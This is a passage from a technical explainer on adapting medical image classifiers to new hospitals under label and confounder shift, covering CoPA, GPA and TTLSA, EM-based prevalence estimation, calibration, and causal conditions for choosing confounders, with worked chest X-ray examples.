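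The final layer is a softmax, which forces the scores to add up to one. The ratios in the example, 1.5 and 0.5, add up to two, so the network can't output them. It can output 0.75 and 0.25, which are in the same proportion and therefore lead to the same corrected prediction. These scores are the predictions for an imaginary hospital where both labels are equally common within each projection.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested CoPA on coloured handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is 5 or higher, and the confounder is whether it is red or green. A single coefficient sets both the link between digit and colour and the frequency of high digits at each simulated site. By their formulas, 95% of red images and 1% of green ones show a high digit at the training site with the stronger link. At the test site, the figures are about 5% and 2%. CoPA had a higher F1 score there than all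 its competitors when the two variables shared a common cause and there were two training sites. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the model finds.)

CoPA even beat a model that was given the digits in grey and so couldn't use colour. We can learn little about colour from that result, because high digits make up 48% and 41% of the images at the two training sites but only 3% at the test site. The grey model did not adjust for this difference, which Nguyen and colleagues themselves give as the reason for CoPA's advantage.

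The ten collections of skin images, whose shares of melanoma differ widely, are a harder test. They hold about 70,000 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, and the confounders are the patient's age and sex and the part of the body shown. Seven collections were used for training and one for choosing between versions of each model. CoPA outperformed the other methods on the remaining two, one from New York with 20.8% melanomas and one from Sydney with 7.1%.

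For the chest films, the team trained on the NIH collection alone, with age, sex and projection as confounders. CoPA again had the highest F1 on the Spanish PadChest films. But pneumonia prevalence was 8.2% there and 4.9% in training, a much smaller change than in the skin images. The team used the Stanford films, where prevalence was much higher, only to choose between versions of the model.

In these comparisons, CoPA had information that its competitors lacked. The medical collections came without a separate list of labels and confounders, so the team estimated the test site's prevalence from that site's own labels, using the split into halves. Some competitors received unlabelled images from the test site, but none received labels. The results therefore show that knowing the prevalence helps, but not that CoPA makes better use of the same data.

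F1 is also an awkward measure for this correction. In the flag example, an uncorrected classifier at site b diagnoses disease in every patient with a flagged film, with a precision of 25%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 0.39 for the disease. The corrected classifier gives these patients a 25% chance of disease, so "healthy" is the most likely label for everyone. The correction raises accuracy from 72% to 90% but reduces F1 to zero. A correct probability can still be useful to a doctor who would order a CT scan at a 25% risk, but a score based on the most likely label doesn't measure that.

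In the digit experiments, Nguyen and colleagues estimated prevalence from between 10 and 100,000 label–colour pairs from the test site, and F1 generally rose with the number of pairs. Assuming that both labels were equally common generally worked badly. Using the overall frequency P(Y) instead of P(Y|Z) was acceptable when digit and colour were almost unrelated, and also for the Sydney skin images.

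### Estimating the frequencies from unlabelled films

A hospital that wants a classifier for a new disease may have no diagnoses to count. Its unlabelled films still contain information about prevalence. In the example, 36% of the AP films at site b have the flag. If π is the share of sick patients, then

0.36 = 0.9 · π + 0.3 · (1 − π)

and so π = 0.1, without a single diagnosis from site b.

With real films there is no single flag to count, and most methods use expectation-maximisation (EM), an iterative way of fitting a model when some variables are missing. Saerens and colleagues proposed it for label frequencies in 2002. Sun and colleagues apply it to disease and projection together in their method TTLSA (Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation). They train a classifier that predicts both from the film, P_a(Y,Z|X), and then proceed in four steps:

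1. Start with the training frequencies, π(y,z) = P_a(y,z).
2. For each unlabelled film x, compute π(y,z) · P_a(y,z|x) / P_a(y,z) for every combination, and rescale the results to add up to one. This is the correction formula, with the current guess in place of the true frequencies.
3. Average these probabilities over all the films and use the averages as the new π(y,z).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

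The probability of disease for a film is then the sum over projections, so the new hospital doesn't need to record Z. In the flag example, where the projection is known and only the prevalence is unknown, the estimate starts at 50% and moves to 35%, 27%, 22% and 19%, toward the true value of 10%. It converges slowly because a single flag is weak evidence.

EM can't get stuck on a poor solution here, as it can in many other problems. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020) that the likelihood is a concave function of the label frequencies, so it has no local maximum below the highest one. The same proof covers combined labels. For cases with many combinations and few films, Sun and colleagues also offer a version that adds a small artificial count to each combination, which keeps rare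 ones from dropping to zero by chance.

TTLSA was tested on coloured digits and on Stanford chest X-rays, where the label was pleural effusion and the confounder was the patient's sex. In each case, the training mix had a strong link between label and confounder, and the 21 test mixes ranged from a strong link in one direction to a strong link in the other. TTLSA had a higher AUROC than standard training when the test mix differed substantially from the training mix. On the digits, increasing the number of unlabelled images from 64 to 512 brought its performance closer to that of a version given the true frequencies.

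Adaptation doesn't always improve accuracy, though. On a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the most common combination of bird and background fell from 73% of the training images to 39% of the test images, and TTLSA raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%. But on a benchmark of toxic online comments, the most common combination was even more common in the test data than in the training data, and TTLSA scored 85.0% against 88.0% for standard training. Sun and colleagues suggest that standard training does better there because it fits its features to the majority.

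GPA keeps CoPA's image network and replaces the counting with EM. It looks for P_b(Y|Z) instead of P_b(Y,Z), which is possible because the log-likelihood of a case splits into three parts:

log P_b(z) + log P_b(y|z) + log P(x|y,z)

Only the middle part contains the unknown prevalence. GPA represents this prevalence with a small network that takes Z as input and starts with random weights. In each round, GPA uses the current prevalence estimate to correct the predictions for all the films, treats the corrected probabilities as provisional labels, and retrains the small network to predict them from Z. The image network doesn't change.

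The small network can handle a continuous confounder such as age, whereas TTLSA needs a finite list of combinations. However, the network makes the likelihood no longer concave in the quantities being fitted, so GPA may not find the best solution. Nguyen and colleagues also stop after at most five rounds, which would take the flag example only from 50% to 17%. Whole films carry more information than one flag, so GPA should converge faster than in that example, but if the disease is subtle, it could still be far from converged when it stops.

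On the coloured digits, GPA did slightly worse than CoPA, as one would expect of a method that has to infer what CoPA can count. On the skin and chest images it generally did better than CoPA, and it matched or beat the other methods. It was also the best method on a second chest test site, the VinDr collection, which lacks the patients' ages. (GPA can cope with missing confounders because its training randomly replaces them with a placeholder.)

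Surprisingly, GPA outperforms CoPA even though only CoPA uses labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that EM gives better prevalence estimates and may overfit less. This is plausible because the Sydney collection has about 134 melanomas, so each of CoPA's two prevalence networks had to learn how melanoma depends on age, sex and part of the body from about 67 cases. But GPA also includes a calibration step that CoPA lacks, so the improvement may not come from EM alone.

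### Why calibration matters

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, of the films it gives a 70% chance of disease, 70% should come from patients with the disease. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. This doesn't matter if one only wants to rank films, but the correction formula and EM both use the probabilities themselves.

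Suppose the classifier from site a gives flagged AP films a 90% chance of disease instead of 75%, and unflagged ones 5% instead of 12.5%. It still ranks the films in the same order. At site b, however, EM estimates a prevalence of 30% instead of 10%, and the corrected chance of disease for a flagged film is 79% instead of 25%. Even with the true prevalence, the formula would give 50%. Calibration therefore matters for CoPA too, but it matters more for methods that also have to estimate the prevalence.

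Sun and colleagues saw this pattern when they left out calibration on the Stanford films. Every method did worse, and a large gap appeared between TTLSA and the version given the true frequencies. Both used the same uncalibrated classifier, so the gap must come from TTLSA's estimates of those frequencies.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single constant chosen on labelled data held out from training. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often isn't enough, because the average prediction can still differ from the actual label frequencies. In the example above, the overconfident classifier gives an average disease probability of 56% at site a, where 50% of patients are sick. Bias-corrected temperature scaling, which TTLSA uses, also adds an adjustable constant for each label. GPA uses vector scaling, which keeps these constants and gives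 each label its own multiplier.

The additional constants made a large difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Alexandari and colleagues changed the class frequencies drastically and used EM to estimate how much each had grown or shrunk. With 2,000 images, the median squared error was 0.0105 without calibration, 0.0094 with temperature scaling and 0.0004 with bias correction. They also tested retinal photographs, 73% of which showed healthy eyes. When they reduced this share to 50%, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with bias correction. The estimated frequencies were about equally good in both cases, so the larger gain with bias correction came from better probabilities.

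Alexandari and colleagues also recommend taking the old frequencies in the formula from the classifier's average prediction on held-out data from the training site, rather than from the training labels. They proved that EM then estimates no change when nothing has changed. This helps only a little if the classifier is badly calibrated. In the example, replacing 50% with 56% would lower the estimate for site b from 30% to 27%, still far from 10%.

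Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) report similar results for text classification in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to whatever options the user supplies. Jev has no training frequencies for a new task, so they used Jev's average prediction instead. When they changed the label frequencies, EM reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and by 1.8 on hate speech. It had no significant effect on three other data sets. Even without any shift, the gap was 9.5 points on financial news and 27.9 on hate speech, so most of it remained after EM. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the gap much further.

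### When unlabelled films determine the frequencies

EM estimates the frequencies that best fit the unlabelled films. It can find the right ones only if different frequencies would produce different distributions of films.

Suppose the opacity flag is useless on PA films and appears on 30% of them whether or not the patient is sick. Then 30% of the PA films at the new hospital will have the flag, whatever the prevalence there. Each film's corrected probability equals EM's starting guess, the training prevalence, and so does the average. EM therefore stops after one round and returns the training prevalence as its estimate, without warning that the films provided no information about prevalence. The estimate for AP films, where the flag is informative, is unaffected.

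Tasche states the general condition with a matrix for each value of Z. Its columns are the true labels, its rows are features of the film, and each entry is the average of a feature among training cases with that label. For AP films, with "flagged" and "not flagged" as the features, the relation between the matrix and the new site is

0.36 = 0.9 · π + 0.3 · (1 − π)
0.64 = 0.1 · π + 0.7 · (1 − π)

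The frequencies are identifiable, meaning that the unlabelled films determine them uniquely, if we can find as many features as labels such that no column is a linear combination of the others. This is the full-rank condition. With two labels, it requires that the films within every projection contain some information about the disease beyond the projection itself. Where the condition fails, as for the PA films above, the right prediction is the local prevalence, which can be estimated only from labels.

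With three or more labels, the mix of labels at a new site can be ambiguous even if each label has a different distribution of films. Suppose the flag appears on 90% of films with severe disease, 60% with moderate disease and 30% with none. A hospital where 60% of films have the flag could have only moderate cases, or an equal mix of severe cases and healthy patients. Chen and colleagues require the distributions for the different labels to be linearly independent, and point out that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, some pair of sites can't be distinguished using unlabelled data.

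TTLSA needs more information from the films than GPA does when it is given the confounders, because TTLSA must infer the projection as well as the disease from them. In an extreme case, the films have only one visible feature, which appears if the patient is sick, the film is AP, or both. If half the films show it, that could mean that half the patients are sick and all the films are PA, or that nobody is sick and half the films are AP. A hospital that records the projection can at least tell how many PA patients are sick. This is unlikely to be the obstacle with real chest films, because they show their projection clearly.

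For continuous labels, Choi proves a lemma that requires a corresponding condition, called injectivity. Within each kind of weather, two different distributions of the pollution level must never produce the same distribution of sensor readings. If this holds and the mechanism is stable, the readings and the weather in the new city determine the full joint distribution. This is why a stable sensor determined the average pollution level in the earlier example of the new city. Choi's method applies the same principle by trying a family of possible pollution distributions and keeping the one whose predicted readings best match the observed ones.

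Even when the frequencies are identifiable, estimating them can take a lot of data. If the flag appears on 90% of sick patients' films and 30% of healthy patients' films, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged films shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.7 points. If the flag appeared on 32% and 30%, the same error would shift it by 50 points. Choi finds the same problem with sensors that respond weakly compared with their noise, particularly when estimating the spread of pollution as well as its average. With the 90% and 30% rates, the standard error of the estimated prevalence at site b falls from 10 percentage points with 64 films to 3.5 with 512. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how many films GPA needs.

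All of this assumes a stable mechanism. If the machine at site b produces grainier films, so that the flag appears on 40% of healthy patients' films instead of 30%, then 45% of AP films have it, and EM estimates that 25% of the patients are sick. A hospital that counts diagnoses, as CoPA requires, would still get the correct 10%, but its corrected predictions would be wrong because the image network no longer fits the films.

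The methods therefore differ mainly in what they ask of the new site:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed at the new site | Confounders it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPA | Films with labels and confounders, from one or more sites | The confounders of each film, and a list of labels with confounders (films not needed) | Categories or continuous values |
| TTLSA | Films with labels and confounders, plus held-out ones for calibration | Unlabelled films | A limited number of categories |
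| GPA | Films with labels and confounders, from one or more sites, plus held-out ones for calibration | Unlabelled films, preferably with confounders | Categories or continuous values |
| Choi's method (continuous labels) | Readings with labels and confounders, plus held-out ones to set the width of the prediction intervals | Unlabelled readings with confounders | Categories or continuous values |

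## Which variables have to be included

Every correction in the last section takes Z as given. In their paper on GPA, Nguyen and colleagues state that a stable mechanism requires Z to be "the sufficient adjustment set" for confounding. They give no argument for this requirement and leave open what happens if a confounder is missing. The phrase comes from research on causal effects, where it means the variables one has to hold fixed to measure the effect of one thing on another. The requirement for a stable mechanism is similar but not identical.

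### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Given all its direct causes, the film has the same distribution at every site. If this fails, no choice of Z will help.

2. Suppose Z leaves out a direct cause W, while Y, Z and W together include all the direct causes of the film and none of its effects. Then the film's distribution given Y and Z is an average over W:

P_e(X|Y,Z) = Σ_w P(X|Y,Z,W=w) · P_e(W=w|Y,Z)

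3. By Bayes' rule, the weights in this average are

P_e(W|Y,Z) = P_e(Y|W,Z) · P_e(W|Z) / P_e(Y|Z)

The weights depend on how common W is at each hospital and how often it occurs with the disease. If hospitals differ in either respect, the weights usually differ too. If W also affects the film, P(X|Y,Z) usually differs between hospitals as well, which violates the assumption. Each way the assumption can fail leads to a condition that Z must meet.

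### Common causes of the disease and the film

Let W be a chronic lung disease that makes pneumonia more likely and also scars the lungs. Suppose, as an extreme example, that half the patients at each of two hospitals have W. At hospital a, 90% of patients with W and 10% of the others have pneumonia. At hospital b, 50% of each group have pneumonia.

Of 1,000 patients at each hospital, 500 have pneumonia. Of those 500, 450 also have the chronic disease at hospital a, but only 250 do at hospital b. So P(W=1|Y=1) is 0.9 at hospital a and 0.5 at hospital b, although each disease is equally common at both hospitals. Pneumonia films from hospital a are therefore more likely to come from patients with scarred lungs.

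The causal graph contains the path E → Y ← W → X. The disease, Y, is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path. Every method that relies on P(X|Y,Z) conditions on the disease, so it can't avoid opening the path.

The part of the path from Y to X is a *back-door path*, meaning a path between Y and X that starts with an arrow into Y. If hospitals differ in how the disease arises, Z must block every back-door path between the disease (Y) and the film (X), so here Z would have to include the chronic disease.

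### Causes of the film that have nothing to do with the disease

Suppose there are two brands of X-ray detector, and each hospital assigns patients to them at random. Hospital a takes 80% of its films with the first brand and hospital b takes 20%. Within each hospital, the detector has no association with the disease, so it isn't a confounder there even in the loose sense used in this literature. But films from the two brands look different, and the share of pneumonia patients imaged with each brand differs between the hospitals, so P(X|Y) differs too.

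The patient's sex can have the same effect. Sex is clearly visible on a chest X-ray, so at a veterans' hospital, where most patients are men, the X-rays of pneumonia patients would have a different distribution than at Stanford. Someone looking only at the Stanford data that Janizek and colleagues used could wrongly leave sex out, because it was almost unrelated to pneumonia there.

The path here is E → W → X, which does not pass through the disease. Y and Z together must block every path from the site to the film that avoids Y.

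Together, the two conditions ensure that X is independent of the site given Y and Z, because they leave no open path from the site to the film. The condition just stated blocks every path that avoids the disease. If a path passes through the disease and leaves it along an outgoing arrow (Y → ...), fixing Y blocks it. If it leaves against an incoming arrow (Y ← ...), the rest of it is a back-door path, which Z blocks. A set Z that gives this independence is a *sufficient set*.

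### The back-door criterion for causal effects

Judea Pearl's back-door criterion addresses a different question: which variables must we hold fixed to measure a causal effect without an experiment? In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) write do(x) for an intervention that sets a variable to x, overriding its usual causes. P(X|do(Y),Z) is the distribution of films we would see if we could give people pneumonia, or prevent it, regardless of their risk factors.

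Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, look for sets of variables that allow a treatment effect to be both estimated without an experiment and carried over to another population. With the disease as the treatment and the film as the outcome, their result amounts to

P_e(X|Y,Z) = P_e(X|do(Y),Z) = P(X|do(Y),Z)

The first equality holds if Z blocks the back-door paths. The second holds if Z is *s-admissible*, meaning it blocks every path from the site to the film once the arrows into Y are removed from the graph. If both equalities hold at every site, P_e(X|Y,Z) does not depend on the site, which is the stable-mechanism assumption.

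Someone who only wants to know how pneumonia changes films at one hospital needs different variables:

| Variable | Needed to measure the effect of the disease on the film? | Needed for a stable mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease that leads to pneumonia and scars the lungs | Yes | Yes, if hospitals differ in how common it is or how often it leads to pneumonia |
| Detector brand, assigned at random | No | Yes, if hospitals use the brands in different proportions |
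| Projection, where staff choose it because of the disease | No, because fixing it hides part of the effect | Yes, if triage differs between hospitals |

Pearl's criterion excludes anything the treatment affects. If pneumonia confines a patient to bed and so leads to an AP film, the look of an AP film is part of the total effect of pneumonia on the image. That part is the problem for transfer between hospitals because it depends on local triage. A sufficient adjustment set in the usual sense could therefore lack both the detector and the projection. Nguyen and colleagues need a set that makes the film independent of the site, and their choice of projection as a confounder fits that reading.

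### The graphical theorem for stable distributions

The theorem of Subbaswamy and colleagues, introduced earlier for predicting the label, also applies with the film as the target. It then requires that the film's mechanism be stable and that no open path from Y or Z to the film contain an arrow that may differ between sites. Omitting the chronic lung disease from Z violates the second condition, because the path Y ← W → X is open and the arrow W → Y differs between the hospitals.

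Taken literally, however, the theorem fails for the randomly assigned detector. No path connects the disease to the detector, so no open path from Y contains an unstable arrow, yet P(X|Y) changes with the mix of brands. Subbaswamy and colleagues start their proof from the fact that a distribution is stable if no open path leads from a site node to the target. The problem is the next step, where they replace each such path with one that starts at the tail of an unstable arrow. That tail doesn't have to be one of the variables being conditioned on. Checking the paths from the site node itself avoids the problem.

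The paper's own chest X-ray example shows that how a variable is recorded also matters. Patients with different diseases visit different departments, and each department has its own equipment and style of film, including text, orientation and colouring. If nobody records the department, a model will use style as a cue for disease and become unreliable when equipment or protocols change. Z has to contain the style itself, or the equipment and settings that determine it. Adding only the department's name wouldn't make the mechanism stable, because cardiology departments at different hospitals may produce films in different styles.

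A general method also exists for deciding whether a classifier can be transferred. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), Pearl and Bareinboim posed the problem in 2011 for cases where only some of the variables are observed, and Correa and Bareinboim later developed a complete algorithm for it. Like the two conditions above, this method takes the causal graph as given. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that leaving a cause out of a variable's equation is an empirical claim. For chest films, leaving out an arrow from the site to the film is a claim about every machine and radiographer at the hospitals concerned.

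### What can be left out

Recording every cause of a film is impossible, and the formula for the average over W shows that it isn't necessary. W can be left out if P(W|Y,Z) is the same at every site. For example, patients differ in how deeply they breathe in before the exposure, which changes how the lungs look. If depth of breath has the same distribution at every hospital within each group of patients, such as sick patients with AP films, then it adds the same noise everywhere.

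W can also be left out if it affects the film only through Y and Z. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, assume that the label Y and the confounder Z have a hidden common cause U, and that only the distribution of U changes between sites. U might be whether the patient lives in a nursing home, which could make both pneumonia and a portable X-ray more likely. If living in a nursing home has no other effect on the film, hospitals can differ greatly in their share of nursing-home residents without changing P(X|Y,Z). U can then be left out, even though it is a confounder in the textbook sense of a common cause of two other variables.

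If W has only two values, such as present and absent, leaving it out can be harmless only in these two ways. With more values, differences can also cancel out by chance. Lelova and colleagues assume that similar coincidences don't occur.

Even a common cause of the disease and the film can sometimes be left out. Suppose researchers select a second collection from hospital a's patients by diagnosis, so that 10% have pneumonia instead of 50%. The chronic lung disease still affects 90% of the pneumonia patients, because the researchers changed how many sick patients they included, not which people became sick. The back-door path is open, but P(W|Y) hasn't changed. The back-door condition is therefore needed when prevalence differs because the disease arises differently, but not when it differs only because researchers selected cases by label.

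More than one set of variables can be sufficient. If the year a hospital bought its equipment affects films only by determining the type of detector, then recording either the year or the type blocks the path. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) makes the same point about s-admissible sets, and notes that such a set can be empty. In its example, loosely based on a Finnish trial on preventing cognitive decline, the set consists of high blood pressure and the APOE-ε4 gene variant.

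### When adding a variable does harm

Sun and colleagues write that the assumption becomes more plausible as Z includes more factors. This is true if Z already contains every direct cause of the film apart from the disease, because premise 1 then guarantees stability, and adding any variable that isn't an effect of the film preserves it. If Z is missing any of those causes, adding a variable can make a stable mechanism unstable.

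Suppose that 20% of patients at each of two hospitals are very heavy, that their weight is unrelated to the disease, and that nobody records it. Films are hazy for 50% of very heavy patients and 10% of the others. At each hospital, 18% of films are therefore hazy, so the mechanism is stable without any Z.

Suppose we add the type of bed to Z. Hospital a gives reinforced beds to all its very heavy patients and to nobody else, while hospital b assigns beds at random. Among patients in reinforced beds, 50% of films are hazy at hospital a and 18% at hospital b. Among patients in ordinary beds, 10% are hazy at hospital a and 18% at hospital b. The bed has no effect on the film, but it is a collider on the path E → bed ← weight → X, and conditioning on it opens the path.

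The theorem by Tasche that stability carries over to larger sets of features doesn't apply here, because the bed isn't visible in the film.

Lelova and colleagues give similar examples for treatment effects. In one, a single variable meets both of their conditions, but adding a second violates s-admissibility. In another, the empty set and a single variable each work, but adding a second variable to the first violates both conditions.

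The projection can be a collider. It has to be in Z, since hospitals differ in triage and AP films look different from PA films. But if the patient's severity affects both the staff's choice of projection and the film, then conditioning on the projection opens the path E → Z ← severity → X.

Suppose half the pneumonia patients at each hospital are severely ill, and an AP film shows a shadow in 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. Hospital a takes AP films only of severe cases, so 90% of its AP films of pneumonia patients show a shadow. Hospital b takes AP films of everyone, so its figure is 75%. P(X|Y,Z) differs even though the hospitals have identical patients and machines. Leaving out the projection would instead leave the path E → Z → X open. In this example, only the projection and severity together form a sufficient set.

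The confounders that Nguyen and colleagues used for their chest films are enough only if severity doesn't affect the film, or if it has the same distribution at every hospital among patients with the same diagnosis, age, sex and projection. The same distribution is unlikely when triage policies differ, because triage is meant to sort patients by how ill they are. In the earlier example, where one hospital took AP films of 80 out of 100 pneumonia patients and the other of 20 out of 100, the mechanism was stable only because severity played no part.

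A sensible rule is to add variables that affect the film and to be wary of fields that only reflect local policy. Variables affected by the film are particularly risky. For example, if radiologists order a CT scan when they see a shadow, and hospitals differ in how readily they do so, adding "CT ordered" to Z causes the same distortion as selecting patients by their images.

### Overlap and the cost of a large Z

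The name of the hospital always satisfies the assumption as a choice of Z, because once Z is known, knowing the hospital adds nothing. But a new hospital has a name that never occurred in training, so the assumption gives no information about its films. The same problem arises with a detector model that only one hospital owns.

A useful Z therefore needs overlap as well as sufficiency. *Variable selection for transportability* requires that every value of the s-admissible set that occurs in the target population has a non-zero probability of occurring in the source population and of receiving the treatment. For a classifier, every combination of label and confounders at the new hospital must also occur in the training data, which becomes harder to satisfy with each variable added to Z.

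Each added variable leaves fewer cases in each combination of values. Of the 26,202 NIH films that Nguyen and colleagues used for training, 4.9%, or about 1,280, show pneumonia. Ten age bands, two sexes and two projections make 40 combinations, with an average of 32 pneumonia films each. Adding five detector models would reduce the average to about six, and many combinations would be empty because cases aren't spread evenly. A network that takes age as a number doesn't need age bands, but it fills the gaps by interpolating from similar patients, and the stable-mechanism assumption doesn't guarantee that this works.

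Merging categories restores overlap but can hide relevant differences within a category. Sun and colleagues had to merge categories in the toxic-comment benchmark, where the confounder is whether a comment concerns a minority group. The most detailed version of the data has nine values. Other researchers had trained on two values and evaluated on nine, but TTLSA needs the same values in training and in use, so Sun and colleagues used two throughout. If the mix of groups within "minority" differs between sites, the coarser Z may no longer be sufficient, just as Choi's four weather classes may have hidden differences in temperature.

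Nguyen and colleagues say that GPA needs the full set of confounders at every training site. If a hospital wanted to train on several collections and one lacked age, it would have to drop that collection, drop age from Z, or fill in the missing values. At a new site without ages, GPA's placeholder lets the network make a prediction, but that prediction averages over the ages seen in training. It is right only if patients with the same diagnosis and the same remaining confounders have a similar mix of ages at the new site as in training.

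If the confounder is recorded for some cases, a model can learn to predict it for the rest. In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a network on the cases where the confounder was known, used it to fill in the missing values, and then trained their classifier on the completed data. They report good results for the worst-performing groups in their benchmarks with up to 90% of the confounder values missing. The method depends on how well the confounder can be predicted from the input. From a numerical summary of the Stanford chest X-rays, they could predict the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.973 and whether the patient was older than the median with 0.914, but race with only 0.731.

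### Searching for the variables that shift

When the causal graph is unknown, one can try to find Z from data. Chen and colleagues do this with a method called SEES, which uses labelled cases from the training site and unlabelled cases from the new one. SEES relies on the density ratio between the sites, which is the weight each training case needs for the training data to match the new site's data. If the mechanism is stable given Y and Z, this weight depends only on the case's label and Z.

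For features with a limited number of values, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate set of m features.
2. Find the weights, depending only on the label and those features, for which the reweighted training data best match the new site's unlabelled data.
3. Repeat this for every other set of m features, and keep the set with the closest match.

For continuous features, Chen and colleagues instead fit a single weight function and penalize it for depending on many features. This avoids trying every set of features, but it lacks the mathematical guarantees of the other version.

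One test of SEES used data on COVID-19 tests with an artificially created shift. At the training site, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive, but at the new site 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did. The correct weights are 2 for older people who test positive, 1/3 for older people who test negative, 1.25 for younger people who test positive, and 0.83 for younger people who test negative. Age is hard to spot as the cause because the share of older people didn't change, while the frequencies of most other features did. SEES identified age without any labels from the new site. It estimated that the classifier's accuracy would change by 16.7 percentage points, close to the true figure of 15.5. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.58.

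The search works only if few features shift. Suppose the data have just two yes-or-no features, older and feverish. If age is the candidate, each age group has two unknown weights, one for positive cases and one for negative cases, and two frequencies to match, the number of people with fever and the number without. Two equations with two unknowns normally have a solution, so age fits perfectly unless a weight comes out negative. Fever fits perfectly by the same reasoning, so we can't choose between them from the data.

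With a third feature, such as a cough, each age group has four frequencies to match but still only two unknown weights, so a wrong candidate will usually fail to fit. In general, some features must lie outside both the true set and its rival, because only those features distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues point out that there may be no such features if m is more than half the number of features. They also found that, even with enough features, the estimation error often grew as more of them shifted, since there were more weights to estimate.

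Tasche doubts that the best fit identifies the right set of features. Assuming covariate shift makes it possible to match any unlabelled data exactly, even if the assumption is false. And because stability carries over to larger sets, a larger set can always fit at least as well as any smaller set it contains, so the quality of the fit doesn't show when to stop adding features. Tasche also notes that the version for discrete features compares each candidate on a different selection of the data, which may favour the wrong one. Chen and colleagues prove that this version finds the true set with high probability, given enough data, but the proof assumes that a sparse set of recorded features accounts for the whole shift.

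Lelova and colleagues search more cautiously. They compare a randomised trial in one population with ordinary patient records from another, and look for a set of variables such that, after accounting for these variables, the outcome depends on the treatment in the same way in both. If no set passes this test, their method returns none. To limit the search, they prove that if a suitable set exists, there is one within the outcome's *Markov boundary*, the smallest group of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. Their method can't be applied directly to chest films, because nobody can assign pneumonia at random. Without a trial, one can still compare labelled films from two hospitals, but agreement between them would show only that the mechanism is the same at those two.

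## What goes wrong when a confounder is omitted

Few hospitals record everything that affects their films, so Z is usually incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues introduced GPA without settling how much these omissions matter, but we can calculate their effect in simple cases.

### Why the ratio moves

Let W be the omitted confounder, and suppose the mechanism is stable given Y, Z and W. As shown earlier, P_e(X|Y,Z) is then an average of P(X|Y,Z,W) weighted by P_e(W|Y,Z), the site's distribution of W given Y and Z. A network trained without W can learn only this average.

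The corrections use a film only through its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such a film occurs among sick patients than among healthy ones:

L_e(x,z) = P_e(x|Y=1,Z=z) / P_e(x|Y=0,Z=z)

CoPA and GPA rely on this ratio, L_e, being the same at every site. When W is omitted, the numerator is an average over the mix of W among sick patients, and the denominator is an average over the mix among healthy patients. Either mix can differ between sites, so L_e can differ too.

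The odds of disease after seeing a film are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The error in a corrected prediction therefore has two parts:

corrected odds / true odds = (L_a / L_b) · (odds from the assumed prevalence / odds from the true prevalence)

A hospital that counts its diagnoses, as CoPA requires, makes the second factor equal to one. Counting does nothing about the first.

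If W has only two values, the change in the mechanism is a product. Among patients with a given label and Z, the frequency of any feature of the film changes between sites by the change in W's frequency multiplied by the difference W makes to the feature's frequency.

The same averaging causes trouble when X causes Y. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves that P(Y|X) can change when an unobserved confounder becomes more or less common, even though every mechanism stays fixed. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, derive the size of the change for linear models. Suppose that an unobserved confounder W has variance v, that X is W plus independent noise of variance 1, and that Y is X plus W plus further noise. Their formula gives 1 + v/(v+1) as the best slope for predicting Y from X. The slope is 1.5 at a site where v is 1 and 1.8 at a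 site where v is 4, although the effect of X on Y is 1 at both. Giving more weight to training cases that resemble those at the new site, the usual remedy for covariate shift, doesn't help here because the relation between X and Y has changed.

### An unrecorded scanner

In the earlier opacity flag example, half the AP patients at site a were sick. The flag appeared on 90% of the sick patients' AP films and 30% of the healthy patients' AP films. Suppose these rates come from two scanner models, and nobody recorded which scanner took which film. Images from scanner 1 trigger the flag easily, and images from scanner 2 do not. Each scanner works the same way at both sites.

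Site a uses scanner 1 for 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones. Site b uses it for 20% of the sick and 60% of the healthy.

| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | All AP films at site a | All AP films at site b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on a sick patient's film | 95% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Flag on a healthy patient's film | 70% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The 90%, for example, is 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.70. Among sick patients, the share on scanner 1 is 60 percentage points lower at site b than at site a, and the flag rate differs by 25 points between scanners, so the overall flag rate is 0.6 · 0.25, or 15 points, lower at site b. Among healthy patients, it is 0.4 · 0.5, or 20 points, higher. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 3 at site a and 1.5 at site b.

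Suppose 10% of the AP patients at site b are sick. Of 1,000 such patients, 75 of the 100 sick ones and 450 of the 900 healthy ones have a flagged film, so a patient with a flagged film has a 14.3% chance of being sick. The table compares this probability with the result of each correction, and repeats the comparison for a site b where half the patients are sick.

| Chance of disease for a flagged film at site b | If 10% are sick | If 50% are sick |
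|---|---|---|
| True value | 14.3% | 60% |
| No correction | 75% | 75% |
| Correction with the true prevalence | 25% | 75% |
| Correction with the prevalence estimated from unlabelled films | 64.3% | 78% |

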